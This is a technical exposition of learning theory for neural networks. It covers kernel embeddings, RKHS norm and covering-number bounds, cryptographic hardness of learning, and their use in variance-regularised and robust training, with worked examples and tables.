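Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan (2010), in *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, embedded a single neuron with an S-shaped activation in an RKHS. Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2015), in *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, extended the idea to networks with any number of layers. Their kernel is

K(x, x′) = 1/(2 − x·x′),

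which is half of the earlier one. For inputs of length at most 1, it never exceeds 1.

To find the features, write t = x·x′ and expand the kernel as a geometric series:

1/(2 − t) = 1/2 + t/4 + t²/8 + … = Σ_j 2^(−(j+1)) t^j.

Each power t^j is a sum over all ordered choices of j coordinates. For j = 2, it is the sum of x_a x_b · x_a′ x_b′ over all pairs (a, b). The features are therefore all the monomials x_a x_b ⋯ with j factors, for every j, each multiplied by 2^(−(j+1)/2). For an input of length 1, the constant feature accounts for half of the squared length of φ(x), the degree-1 features for a quarter, the degree-2 features for an eighth, and so on.

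Now take a neuron σ(w·x) whose activation has a power series σ(t) = β_0 + β_1t + β_2t² + …. Expanding (w·x)^j in the same way, we find that the neuron needs the coefficient β_j w_a w_b ⋯ on the monomial x_a x_b ⋯. The feature already contains the factor 2^(−(j+1)/2), so the weight on it has to be

2^((j+1)/2) · β_j · w_a w_b ⋯.

Squaring these weights and adding them up over all monomials of degree j gives 2^(j+1) β_j² ‖w‖^(2j). The neuron's squared RKHS norm is therefore

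Σ_j 2^(j+1) β_j² ‖w‖^(2j).

This value is exact if the inputs fill the unit ball. The weights, like the vector (0, ½, ½, 0), don't depend on the order of the coordinates, and no shorter vector gives the same function.

For the squared activation σ(t) = t², the only nonzero coefficient is β_2 = 1, and the norm is √8 · ‖w‖². For σ(t) = t, the norm is 2‖w‖, twice the norm of the same linear function under the kernel x·x′. The factor is 2 because the linear term x·x′ has coefficient 1/4 in the kernel used here, and the norm scales as the inverse square root of that coefficient.

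A network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of neurons, f(x) = u_1σ(w_1·x) + … + u_mσ(w_m·x). By the triangle inequality, its RKHS norm is at most |u_1| + … + |u_m| times the largest norm of any neuron. This bound doesn't otherwise depend on the number of neurons m, so the theorem limits the sum of the absolute output weights and not their Euclidean length.

### Adding layers

Since K(x, x) ≤ 1, the feature vector φ(x) again has length at most 1, and we can use it as an input to the same construction. The kernels for successive hidden layers are

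K_1(x, x′) = 1/(2 − x·x′) and K_p(x, x′) = 1/(2 − K_(p−1)(x, x′)).

Zhang, Lee and Jordan call the resulting algorithm the recursive kernel method. To evaluate the kernel for a network with four hidden layers, we compute one inner product and then apply the function t ↦ 1/(2 − t) four times.

The embedding follows by induction on the layers. Suppose a neuron's total input is g(x) = v·φ_(p−1)(x), where φ_(p−1) is the feature map of the previous kernel and ‖v‖ ≤ λ. The neuron's output σ(v·φ_(p−1)(x)) is then that of a single neuron with weights v and input φ_(p−1)(x), so its squared norm under K_p is at most Σ_j 2^(j+1) β_j² λ^(2j). A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such functions. If the absolute values of its weights add up to at most Λ, the norm of the sum is at most Λ times the largest norm among those functions.

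Lemma 1 of the paper puts these steps together. Assume that the incoming weights of each first-layer neuron have Euclidean length at most Λ, and that the absolute incoming weights of every later neuron, including the output, add up to at most Λ. Define

H(λ) = Λ · √( Σ_j 2^(j+1) β_j² λ^(2j) ).

Then every network of depth D in this class lies in the RKHS of K_(D−1), with norm at most

B = H(H( … H(Λ) … )),

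where H is applied D − 1 times, once for each hidden layer. If B is finite, the Rademacher complexity of the network class is at most B/√n. Neither the width nor the input dimension appears in this bound.

Depth also changes the kernel itself. An input of length 1 always has similarity 1 with itself, but the similarity between two perpendicular inputs of length 1 rises from 1/2 with one hidden layer to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 with two, three and four. A function that outputs 1 on one of these perpendicular inputs and −1 on the other therefore needs a norm of at least 2 with one hidden layer and about 3.2 with four. This increase is small compared with the growth of B.

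### How large the radius becomes

With one hidden layer, the squared activation and Λ = 3, Lemma 1 gives

B = H(3) = 3 · √(8 · 81) ≈ 76.

The bound B/√n then falls to 0.1 at about 583,000 examples. For this activation, the paper instead gives H(λ) = 2Λλ², which lacks a factor of √2. Its radius for one hidden layer, 2Λ², lacks factors of both √2 and Λ and would be 18 here. Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2016) repeat both formulas in the conference version. Their looser bound for any depth, (2Λ)^(2^D − 1), is still correct and gives 216 in this example.

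The radius grows quickly with depth because each layer squares the previous radius. A second hidden layer raises B from 76 to about 49,000 and the number of examples from 583,000 to 245 billion. For a fixed depth, though, B is proportional to a power of Λ, which is Λ³ with one hidden layer and Λ⁷ with two.

S-shaped activations are far more costly. The series for the ordinary sigmoid converges only for inputs smaller than π in absolute value, and the sum in H is infinite at Λ = 3. Zhang, Lee and Jordan therefore analyse a similar curve, σ(t) = ½(1 + erf(√π t)), where erf is the error function from statistics. It rises from 0 to 1 and has slope 1 at t = 0. ReLU has no such series because of its kink, so Lemma 1 doesn't cover it, though the paper treats a smoothed version. For the erf activation and λ ≥ 3, they prove

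H(λ) ≤ Λ · √( ½ + 4λ²(1 + 3eπλ² e^(4πλ²)) ).

At λ = Λ = 3, the exponent 4πλ² is 113, and the right-hand side is about 10^27. Reducing B/√n to 0.1 takes about 10^56 examples.

The result depends strongly on Λ. For one hidden layer, summing the series in Lemma 1 directly gives B ≈ 32 when Λ = 1, which corresponds to about 100,000 examples, and B ≈ 3 billion when Λ = 2. With two hidden layers, the result is useless even for Λ = 1, because B has more than 2,700 digits although no output of such a network exceeds 1.

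### Where the excess comes from

The erf activation stays between 0 and 1, so the network with Λ = 3 never outputs more than 3 in absolute value. Its RKHS norm is large because the power series reaches these moderate values through cancellation. At t = 3, the terms alternate in sign and reach nearly 8 billion in absolute value, but their sum is just below 1. The norm adds the squares of the coefficients, so nothing cancels, and the factor 2^(j+1) further increases the high-degree terms.

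Some of the 10^27 comes from rough estimates. The direct sum gives about 10^23, which reduces the number of examples from 10^56 to 10^48.

More of it comes from the choice of kernel. The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are the same for every activation, whereas *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels* (Scetbon and Harchaoui, 2020) studies a family of kernels that adapts to the activation. To see how much adaptation could help here, we can take kernels of the form Σ_j a_j (x·x′)^j with nonnegative weights a_j that add up to 1. A neuron's squared norm is then Σ_j β_j² ‖w‖^(2j) / a_j. For ‖w‖ = Λ, this is smallest when a_j is proportional to |β_j|Λ^j, and the norm is then |β_0| + |β_1|Λ + |β_2|Λ² + …. This is the same sum that appeared earlier as σ̃(Λ) in the bound of Vardi and colleagues for smooth activations. For the squared activation, the best kernel is (x·x′)² and the radius falls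 from 76 to 27. For erf, the radius falls to about 3 × 10^11.

The rest of the excess disappears only if we leave the RKHS and analyse the network directly. Write the activation as ½ + τ(t), where τ is odd and has slope at most 1. Because the absolute output weights add up to at most Λ, the best network puts all its weight on a single neuron. The constant ½ contributes at most ½/√n. Because τ is odd, the absolute value costs nothing, as in the peeling argument, and contraction bounds the contribution of τ by Λ/√n. Hence

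R̂(F) ≤ Λ(½ + Λ)/√n,

which is 10.5/√n for Λ = 3.

| Bound for the same class (erf, one hidden layer, Λ = 3) | Bound times √n | Examples needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| RKHS, printed estimate | 10^27 | 10^56 |
| RKHS, series summed directly | 10^23 | 10^48 |
| RKHS, best weights on the monomials | 3 × 10^11 | 10^25 |
| Contraction, no RKHS | 10.5 | 11,000 |

With two hidden layers and Λ = 1, the radius of the RKHS ball has thousands of digits, but applying the contraction argument twice bounds the Rademacher complexity of the network class by 2/√n. The radius therefore overstates how much data these networks need, because the ball contains an enormous number of other functions as well as the networks.

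Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a single sigmoid neuron, in terms of the largest slope L of its output when the weight vector has length 1. Suppose L = 3 and we want an error within 0.1 of the best neuron's, with 95% confidence. Their theorem for minimising the training error over neurons shows that about 24,000 examples are enough. The number given by their theorem for the RKHS ball is about 10^44, although they note that this theorem's constants are far from the best possible.

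### Learning from the larger class

The networks are placed inside a larger class, a ball in an RKHS, because this makes the computation easier. Unlike a network's output, the output of a function in an RKHS is linear in its weights w. If the loss is convex in the output, minimising the training risk over the ball is a convex problem, so a standard algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the minimum.

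The weight vector may have infinitely many entries, but we never need to write it down. Any part of w that is perpendicular to all the vectors φ(x_1), …, φ(x_n) adds to the length of w without changing an output on the training data. Some best function in the ball therefore has the form

f̂(x) = α_1K(x_1, x) + … + α_nK(x_n, x),

a fact that theorists call the representer theorem. The algorithm only has to find the n numbers α_i, subject to the constraint that the sum of α_iα_jK(x_i, x_j) over all pairs is at most B².

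Zhang, Lee and Jordan prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of f̂ exceeds that of the best network in the class by at most ε. This requires on the order of B² ln(1/δ)/ε² examples. The bound holds because the uniform deviation of the ball is small at this sample size, so f̂ is nearly as good as the best function in the ball. That function is at least as good as the best network, since the ball contains every network in the class. The running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and B.

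This is improper learning, meaning that f̂ has to predict as well as the best network but does not have to be a network itself. This is no disadvantage if only the predictions matter. The NP-hardness theorems for training ReLU networks also do not apply, because they concern finding the best weights. Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, notes that some classes are NP-hard to learn properly but have fast improper learners.

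"Polynomial" in the paper's title applies when the depth and Λ are constants, but the constant B is about 10^27 for the erf network above. *On the Learnability of Fully-Connected Neural Networks* (2017) later showed that networks with a constant limit on the absolute weights into each neuron are also properly learnable. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in n, d and e^(1/ε²). At ε = 0.1, e^(1/ε²) is about 10^43, so the exponential dependence is now on the accuracy instead of the weight limit.

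### Handwritten digits

In practice, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend choosing B by cross-validation instead of taking it from the theorem, whose worst-case value they expect to be pessimistic for many data sets. In their 2015 experiments, Zhang, Lee and Jordan set B = 100. They used MNIST and three harder versions of it, in which they rotated the digits by random angles, placed a black-and-white image behind them, or did both. Each version had 10,000 training images, 2,000 for validation and 50,000 for testing. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method misclassified.

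| Method | Basic | Rotated | Background | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.53 | 46.01 | 28.05 | 66.93 |
| Fully connected network, 500 hidden neurons | 4.98 | 14.72 | 28.68 | 63.91 |
| LeNet5, a convolutional network | 2.08 | 9.27 | 9.35 | 32.36 |
| Recursive kernel, one hidden layer | 3.31 | 9.71 | 22.39 | 53.72 |
| Recursive kernel, four hidden layers | 3.08 | 8.78 | 22.13 | 52.94 |

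The kernel method made fewer errors than the fully connected network on all four data sets, and the kernel for four hidden layers did slightly better than the kernel for one. LeNet5 did much better than the other methods on the images with backgrounds. Zhang, Lee and Jordan attribute its advantage to the knowledge about images built into its architecture, which a kernel for fully connected networks lacks. They straightened, centred and rescaled the images for the kernel method, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they also used the straightened images for the other methods.

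These experiments show that a ball far smaller than the theorem requires can contain good classifiers for these images, but they are not evidence for the bound. The images had length 1, so K(x, x) = 1, and with B = 100 and n = 10,000 the complexity of the ball lies between 0.71 and 1. For a margin of 1, the guarantee on the error rate is vacuous. The ball is also too small for Lemma 1 to guarantee that it contains most networks. With one hidden layer, the lemma covers erf networks only up to Λ ≈ 1.1.

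### A limit on fast algorithms

The radius is a power of Λ for squared activations but grows roughly like e^(2πΛ²) for erf. Zhang, Lee and Jordan proved that, if a certain cryptographic assumption holds, no S-shaped or ReLU-like activation allows a running time polynomial in Λ. The result covers networks with a single hidden layer and applies to every learning algorithm, including improper ones.

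The proof starts from a hardness result for learning intersections of halfspaces. A halfspace classifier outputs +1 on one side of a plane and −1 on the other, and an intersection of T halfspaces outputs +1 only where all T do. Klivans and Sherstov proved in 2006 that, under the assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn intersections of T = d^ρ halfspaces, for any fixed ρ > 0, when the inputs have coordinates 1 or −1. Their halfspaces have integer weights of at most polynomial size.

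A network can imitate such an intersection with one S-shaped neuron per halfspace. If the weights are large enough, each neuron outputs at least 1 − 1/(4T) where its halfspace is +1 and at most 1/(4T) where it is −1. The network multiplies the sum of these outputs by 4 and subtracts 4T − 2. If all the halfspaces are +1, the result is at least 4T − 1 − (4T − 2) = 1. If at least one is −1, the result is at most −2 + 1/T ≤ −1.

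The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is then zero on every example. A learner whose expected loss is within ε of this network's therefore misclassifies at most a fraction ε of new inputs. The weights in the construction are polynomial in d, so a learner that ran in time polynomial in Λ would learn intersections of halfspaces in time polynomial in d, contradicting Klivans and Sherstov's theorem. For a ReLU-like activation, the difference σ(t) − σ(t − 1) is S-shaped, so two such neurons can replace one S-shaped neuron.

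This kind of hardness arises even for a single neuron. When the labels may be noisy, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already proved a similar result for one sigmoid neuron, and *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022) shows that it is hard to do even slightly better than guessing when learning a single halfspace.

The hardness result also limits RKHS embeddings. If a kernel were fast to compute, bounded by 1, and placed all these networks in a ball whose radius is polynomial in Λ and d, the convex algorithm above would learn them in polynomial time. Under the assumption, no such kernel exists, so part of the explosion is unavoidable for any method that embeds the networks in the RKHS of a fast kernel. But the theorem only shows that the radius must grow faster than every power of Λ, and gives no value for it at Λ = 3. For a single sigmoid neuron,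 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replace the activation's exact series with a polynomial that matches the activation to within ε, and the logarithm of their radius grows like L ln(L/ε), compared with L² for the erf series.

The theorem concerns the time needed to find a good predictor and gives no lower bound on the amount of data. The contraction bound implies that about 11,000 examples are enough to reduce the complexity of the erf network class with Λ = 3 to 0.1, whether or not a fast algorithm exists. A computationally hard problem can have a small sample complexity, because the examples may determine a good function that no known algorithm can find quickly.

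### Whether the assumption still holds

The assumption concerns lattices. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some fixed vectors, such as the corners of an endless grid. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the shortest nonzero vector in every r-dimensional lattice where that vector is shorter than every vector not parallel to it by a factor of roughly r^1.5. Klivans and Sherstov relied on the assumption through Oded Regev's public-key encryption system. Intersections of halfspaces can express the system's decryption step, so an algorithm that learned such intersections quickly would break the system.

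Nobody has proved the assumption. In August 2026, Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s led to the quantum algorithm for factoring, challenged it with a draft that claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem linked to the shortest-vector problem above. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), three other researchers proved within ten days that the algorithm cannot work and released computer-checkable code for their proof. Simon revised his paper in October, but the refutation still holds.

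In November, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. The algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the algorithm exploits this regularity and gives an advantage only at sizes far beyond those in use. The hardness theorem assumes only that the problem is hard for lattices in general, which need not have this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems with unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on either kind of lattice.

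The assumption still stood at the end of November 2026. A quantum algorithm for general lattices would not refute it for ordinary computers, although it would remove much of the reason to believe it.

Tiegel makes the stronger assumption that lattice problems of this kind take exponential time even on a quantum computer, as they do with all known algorithms. Under this assumption, intersections of halfspaces in N dimensions are hard to learn if the number of halfspaces grows faster than ln ln N. Klivans and Sherstov needed a much larger number, a power of N.

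Tiegel also proves a result that doesn't assume that lattice problems are hard. It applies only to statistical query algorithms, which use approximate averages of the data rather than individual examples. To learn an intersection of k halfspaces, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many averages or an accuracy of about N^(−ck) for some constant c > 0. Estimating averages that accurately from random data would take about N^(2ck) examples.

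## Covering the RKHS ball instead of the network class

If an embedding places every network of a class in an RKHS ball of radius B, any ε-cover of the ball is also an ε-cover of the class, so the entropy of the class is at most that of the ball. Most of the cover's centres are not networks, but this rarely matters in generalisation proofs. When it does, we can replace each centre with a network within ε of it, drop the centres that have no such network, and obtain a 2ε-cover.

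The RKHS ball is easier to cover than the network class because it has no layers. Each function in the ball has the form w·φ(x) with ‖w‖ ≤ B, so we only have to cover a set of vectors. One cover uses only the radius, and its entropy grows like B². Another drops the features that barely affect the output, and its entropy grows only with powers of ln B but depends heavily on the input dimension d. Both assume that K(x, x) is at most 1.

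### A cover from the radius alone

Massart's lemma shows that a class with few functions has a small complexity. Sudakov's inequality, a standard result on Gaussian variables, goes in the opposite direction: a class with many functions far apart has a large complexity. It uses the Gaussian complexity Ĝ(F), which replaces the random signs in the Rademacher complexity with independent standard normal numbers g_1, …, g_n. If F contains N functions and every two of them are more than ε apart on the data, then

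Ĝ(F) ≥ (ε/2) · √(ln N / n).

To turn this into a cover, we pick functions from F one at a time, each more than ε from all those already picked. When no such function remains, every member of F lies within ε of a picked function, so the picked functions form an ε-cover. Sudakov's inequality bounds how many there are.

For the RKHS ball, the calculation with random signs carries over, because g_i g_j has mean zero for i ≠ j and g_i² has mean 1. Hence Ĝ ≤ B/√n, and combining the two inequalities gives

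ln N(ball, ε) ≤ 4B²/ε².

With B = 10 and ε = 0.1, the entropy is at most 40,000, whatever the input dimension and the number of examples.

The entropy does grow quadratically in B/ε when the kernel has enough features. Suppose the n training inputs have orthonormal feature vectors. The outputs of the functions in the RKHS ball then fill an n-dimensional ball of radius B. Each centre covers a ball of radius ε√n, so comparing volumes shows that we need at least (B/(ε√n))^n centres. If n is about B²/(eε²), the entropy is at least n/2, or about 0.18B²/ε².

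Some proofs need a cover that is accurate at every training input and not just on average. Ni and Huo (2024), in *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics*, restate a theorem of this kind for linear functions, which Tong Zhang proved in 2002. The bound doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, and n feature vectors span at most n dimensions, so it also applies to the RKHS ball:

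log₂ N ≤ (6B/ε)² · log₂( 2⌈4B/ε + 2⌉n + 1 ).

For B = 10, ε = 0.1 and n = 50,000, this bound is about 6.3 million in natural logarithms, compared with 40,000 for the average distance.

Neither cover improves on the Rademacher bound for the ball. If we put the entropy 4B²/ε² into Dudley's bound with n = 50,000, the best choice of α gives 111B/√n, while the direct calculation gave B/√n. Such a cover is useful only when a proof requires one.

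Even then, we may not need the ball to bound the entropy of the networks. Ni and Huo quote the general inequality Ĝ ≤ 2√(ln n) · R̂, so any Rademacher bound for a network class gives an entropy bound through Sudakov's inequality. For the erf networks with one hidden layer and Λ = 3, we can avoid the logarithm because contraction also works with Gaussian variables. Contraction gives Ĝ ≤ 10.5/√n, and Sudakov's inequality then bounds the entropy by 44,000 at ε = 0.1. For the ball of radius about 10^27 that contains these networks, Sudakov's inequality gives an upper bound of 4 × 10^56.

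### Cutting off the features at degree J

For the kernel 1/(2 − x·x′), the features of degree j are monomials with a factor 2^(−(j+1)/2), and their squares add up to at most 2^(−(j+1)). Dropping all features of degree above J therefore changes the output at any input by at most

B · √( 2^(−(J+2)) + 2^(−(J+3)) + … ) = B · 2^(−(J+1)/2).

The remaining functions are polynomials of degree at most J in d variables. Monomials that differ only in the order of their factors are equal, so the polynomials form a space of dimension

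C(d+J, d) = (d+J)! / (d! J!).

In a space of M dimensions, (1 + 2B/η)^M centres are enough to cover a ball of radius B to within η. We take η = ε/2. Two functions within ε/2 of each other in RKHS norm also differ by at most ε/2 at every input, because K(x, x) ≤ 1. If we choose J large enough for the truncation to cost no more than the other ε/2, we get a cover in the sup norm with

ln N(ball, ε) ≤ C(d+J, d) · ln(1 + 4B/ε), where J + 1 ≥ 2 log₂(2B/ε).

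For B = 10^27 and ε = 0.1, the smallest allowed J is 188. With two input coordinates, the space of polynomials has 17,955 dimensions. Each dimension contributes ln(4 × 10^28) ≈ 66 to the entropy, for a total of about 1.2 million.

| Radius of the ball, ε = 0.1 | From the radius alone | Truncated, d = 2 | Truncated, d = 10 | Truncated, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 10 (J = 15) | 40,000 | 815 | 20 million | 10^32 |
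| B = 10^27 (J = 188) | 4 × 10^56 | 1.2 million | 1.3 × 10^18 | more than 10^207 |

The entropy now depends on the radius B only through logarithms. Summing the series for the erf networks directly lowered the radius from 10^27 to 10^23, which reduces the entropy for d = 2 only from 1.2 million to about 750,000. But J grows with ln(B/ε), and for fixed d the dimension grows like J^d, so the entropy is of order (ln(B/ε))^(d+1), with the input dimension d in the exponent. Truncation gives the smaller entropy for up to 54 input coordinates at B = 10^27, but only for up to four at B = 10.

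Truncation also gives finite answers for deeper networks. The kernel for two hidden layers is (2 − t)/(3 − 2t) with t = x·x′, and its series coefficients fall like (2/3)^j. Containing the erf networks with two hidden layers and Λ = 1 requires a ball of radius roughly 10^2700, but even that ball has an entropy of only about 3 trillion for d = 2 and ε = 0.1.

This can be compared with the requirement from the radius alone for a loss that takes values between 0 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz in the output. At ε = 0.1, the uniform deviation is then at most 0.2 + √(ln N / (2n)), apart from a small term for the confidence level.

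| Method (erf, one hidden layer, Λ = 3) | Examples needed | What they achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Radius alone | 10^56 | Rademacher complexity of 0.1 |
| Truncated cover, d = 2 | 59 million | Deviation of 0.3 |
| Truncated cover, d = 10 | 7 × 10^19 | Deviation of 0.3 |
| Contraction, any d | 11,000 | Rademacher complexity of 0.1 |

For two-dimensional inputs, truncation removes nearly all of the excess in the radius, but the RKHS approach still needs thousands of times more examples than analysing the networks directly. Even a weight grid gives a smaller cover than the RKHS ball does if the hidden layer has fewer than about 45,000 neurons.

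### How fast the eigenvalues fall

Truncation works for any kernel whose features shrink quickly, but monomials are not always the best features to sort by size. A more general method uses the eigenfunctions of the kernel. A function e is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ if averaging K(x, y)e(y) over random inputs y gives λe(x). Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, state the resulting expansion for continuous kernels on a closed and bounded set of inputs:

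K(x, x′) = λ_1 e_1(x) e_1(x′) + λ_2 e_2(x) e_2(x′) + …, with λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ ….

The features are then √λ_i · e_i(x). The eigenfunctions have mean square 1, and the product of any two different ones has mean zero. In root-mean-square distance over the input distribution, the RKHS ball is therefore an ellipsoid with half-axes B√λ_1, B√λ_2 and so on. Dropping every axis after the M-th moves each function in the ball by at most B√λ_(M+1). The entropy is then at most M ln(1 + 4B/ε), where M is the number of eigenvalues above (ε/2B)².

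This count recovers the quadratic bound up to a logarithm. The eigenvalues sum to the average of K(x, x), which is at most 1, so at most 4B²/ε² of them can exceed (ε/2B)². If the eigenvalues decay faster than this bound requires, the entropy is smaller.

Sobolev spaces have polynomial decay. The Sobolev space of order s contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s have a finite mean square. Li and colleagues note that it is an RKHS if s > d/2, and that its eigenvalues then fall like i^(−2s/d). Solving for M shows that the entropy is of order

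(B/ε)^(d/s).

The condition s > d/2 keeps the exponent below 2. The exponent approaches 2, which gives the quadratic bound, as s approaches d/2, where the Sobolev space stops being an RKHS. Lowering the exponent to 1 requires the functions to have as many derivatives as the input has dimensions, which means ten for ten-dimensional inputs and 784 for 784-pixel images.

The Gaussian kernel e^(−‖x−x′‖²/2) has much faster decay. Its features of degree j carry a factor 1/√(j!) in place of 2^(−(j+1)/2), so truncation costs at most B/√((J+1)!) on inputs of length at most 1. For B = 10^27 and ε = 0.1, J falls from 188 to 45. The entropy is about 71,000 for d = 2 and 2 × 10^12 for d = 10. In general it is of order

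(ln(B/ε))^(d+1) / (ln ln(B/ε))^d.

Kühn proved in 2011 that this order is exact for inputs in a cube, so no cleverer cover removes d from the exponent.

A smaller RKHS ball does not help if the networks lie outside it. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, suggest that the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel may also contain networks with limited absolute weights. But when the inputs fill the unit ball in two or more dimensions, this RKHS contains no neuron except one whose output is always zero. Every function in a Gaussian RKHS extends to the whole space in exactly one smooth way, and this extension fades to zero far from the origin. A neuron σ(w·x) is constant along any direction perpendicular to w, so it cannot fade to zero unless it is zero everywhere. Functions in the Gaussian RKHS can approximate networks as closely as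 we like, but the radius of the ball needed then depends on the accuracy of the approximation.

### Kernels on the sphere

Kernels that depend only on x·x′ are easier to analyse when every input has length 1. Scetbon and Harchaoui work out their eigenvalues for inputs spread evenly over the sphere. The eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sines and cosines, and all harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue. The circle has two harmonics per degree, but in ten dimensions there are 54 of degree 2, and the number grows like the eighth power of the degree. Eigenvalues that fall rapidly from one degree to the next can therefore fall slowly when each is counted as many times as it repeats.

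Scetbon and Harchaoui distinguish three cases by how fast the coefficients b_m of (x·x′)^m in the kernel decay. In the first, the ratio b_m/b_(m−1) shrinks like a power of m, as for the Gaussian kernel. In the second, the coefficients fall geometrically, as for 1/(2 − x·x′), where b_m = 2^(−(m+1)). In this second case, the i-th eigenvalue behaves like e^(−c·i^(1/(d−1))), where c depends on d, and the entropy is of order (ln(1/ε))^d. The exponent is d instead of d + 1 because the sphere has one dimension fewer than the ball.

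They conclude that a class with geometric decay behaves much like a finite-dimensional one. This is correct for fixed d, but the dimension can be very large. For B = 10^27 and ε = 0.1, the polynomials of degree at most 188 on the sphere form a space of dimension 377 if d = 2 and 2 × 10^15 if d = 10. The corresponding entropies are about 25,000 and 10^17.

In the third case, the coefficients decay only like m^(−α). The entropy bound is then of order (1/ε)^(2/p), where p = (d/2 + α − 3/2)/(d − 1). This improves on the quadratic bound only if p > 1, which requires α > (d + 1)/2. The kernel π − arccos(x·x′), which appears in the theory of very wide ReLU networks, has α = 3/2. For d = 10, the exponent 2/p is then 3.6, so the bound is worse than the quadratic bound obtained from the radius alone.

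C(d+J, d), a polynomial of degree d in J, is also a polynomial of degree J in d, which matters when we fix the accuracy and let d grow. Cranko and colleagues study this case for the kernel 1/(2 − x·x′), with inputs distributed uniformly over the unit ball. They estimate that about d^(log₂(1/τ)+1) eigenvalues exceed τ. For a fixed τ this number is polynomial in d, but the exponent rises as τ shrinks. At τ = 0.01 and d = 784, the number is about 10^22.

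### Covers in variance regularisation

Covering numbers also appear in methods that change the training objective, and two of these could in principle use a cover of an RKHS ball. One is variance regularisation, which penalises variation in a function's loss between training examples, because the average loss is more reliable when the variance is lower. The penalty usually makes the objective non-convex, even if the loss is convex.

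Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, avoid this by reweighting the training examples. They let an adversary choose weights p_1, …, p_n that add up to 1 and satisfy

½ · [ (np_1 − 1)² + … + (np_n − 1)² ] ≤ ρ,

where ρ sets how far the weights may move from 1/n. Training then minimises the largest weighted loss the adversary can achieve. If the losses vary enough, this equals the average loss plus √(2ρV/n), where V is the variance of the losses on the training set. The objective is convex whenever the loss is.

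Their main theorem uses a covering number between the sup norm and the data distance. It takes any 2n inputs, measures the distance between two loss functions by their largest difference on those inputs, and uses the largest covering number that any choice of inputs can produce. The 2n comes from a ghost sample, as in symmetrisation. Let N be this covering number and let the losses have a range of M. With probability at least 1 − 2(3N + 1)e^(−t), every function in the class satisfies

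expected loss ≤ worst reweighted loss + 11Mρ/(3n) + (2 + 4√(2t/n))ε,

provided that ρ ≥ 9t and n ≥ 8M²/t. For the probability to be useful, t must exceed ln N, so ρ has to be more than nine times the entropy.

Duchi and Namkoong apply the theorem to classes of finite VC dimension, to linear models and to losses that are Lipschitz in a limited number of parameters, but not to neural networks. In all of these applications, the entropy grows only with ln(1/ε). One example estimates the median of a distribution on −1, 0 and 1, with a single parameter and an entropy of at most 2 ln(1/ε). The excess risk of their method is at most 45 ln n / n with high probability. If the distribution puts probability 1/√n on 0, ordinary training has an excess risk of at least 1/√n with a probability of at least about 9% for n ≥ 20.

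For RKHS balls, they abandon covers because the entropy grows at least exponentially with the input dimension, even for the Gaussian kernel. This growth applies to covers like the truncated one. Zhang's bound for linear functions does not depend on the input dimension and uses exactly the distance the theorem requires, but it leads to weak guarantees. For B = 10, ε = 0.1 and a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, the term 11Mρ/(3n) falls below 1 only at about 320 million examples. Even with the best ε for each n, the additive error shrinks like n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, whereas the theorem is meant to give a rate close to 1/n.

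Instead they use a localised Rademacher complexity, which considers only functions whose mean squared loss is at most r. For the absolute error |f(x) − y| and an RKHS ball of radius 1, they bound it, up to a constant, by

√(r/n) + √( (min(λ_1, r) + min(λ_2, r) + …) / n ).

This formula uses the eigenvalues directly, without a cover. The value of r at which the bound equals r determines the additive error. This value is of order n^(−2/3) when the eigenvalues fall like j^(−2), as they do for a simple Sobolev kernel on an interval. At n = 50,000, n^(−2/3) is about 0.0007, compared with about 0.0045 for 1/√n.

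For the Gaussian kernel, Duchi and Namkoong assume eigenvalues of order e^(−j²) and obtain √(ln n)/n. Scetbon and Harchaoui list a slower, geometric decay for normally distributed inputs in one dimension, which would give ln n / n. The eigenvalues decay even more slowly with more input dimensions. Using a ball of radius B multiplies every eigenvalue by B², so the radius matters little when the decay is fast, just as in the truncated cover.

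### Covers in robust training

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) use an adversary that replaces each training example z_0 with the point z that maximises the loss at z minus γ times a penalty for moving from z_0 to z. For images, the penalty is the squared Euclidean distance, and the label has to stay the same. Training minimises the average of these maxima. Finding the best z is a concave problem that gradient ascent solves if γ is large enough and the activation is smooth, but it is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

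Their guarantee covers every distribution that the adversary can reach from the true one at an average cost of at most r. The expected loss on any of them is at most γr plus the average of the maxima on the training set, plus an error term proportional to

(1/√n) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of √(ln N(F, Mε)) dε,

where M is a limit on the size of the loss. This is Dudley's integral with covers of the loss functions in the sup norm. The sup norm matters here because the adversary can move an example away from the training inputs, where a data cover guarantees nothing. A truncated cover of an RKHS ball would satisfy this requirement, but one from Sudakov's inequality would not.

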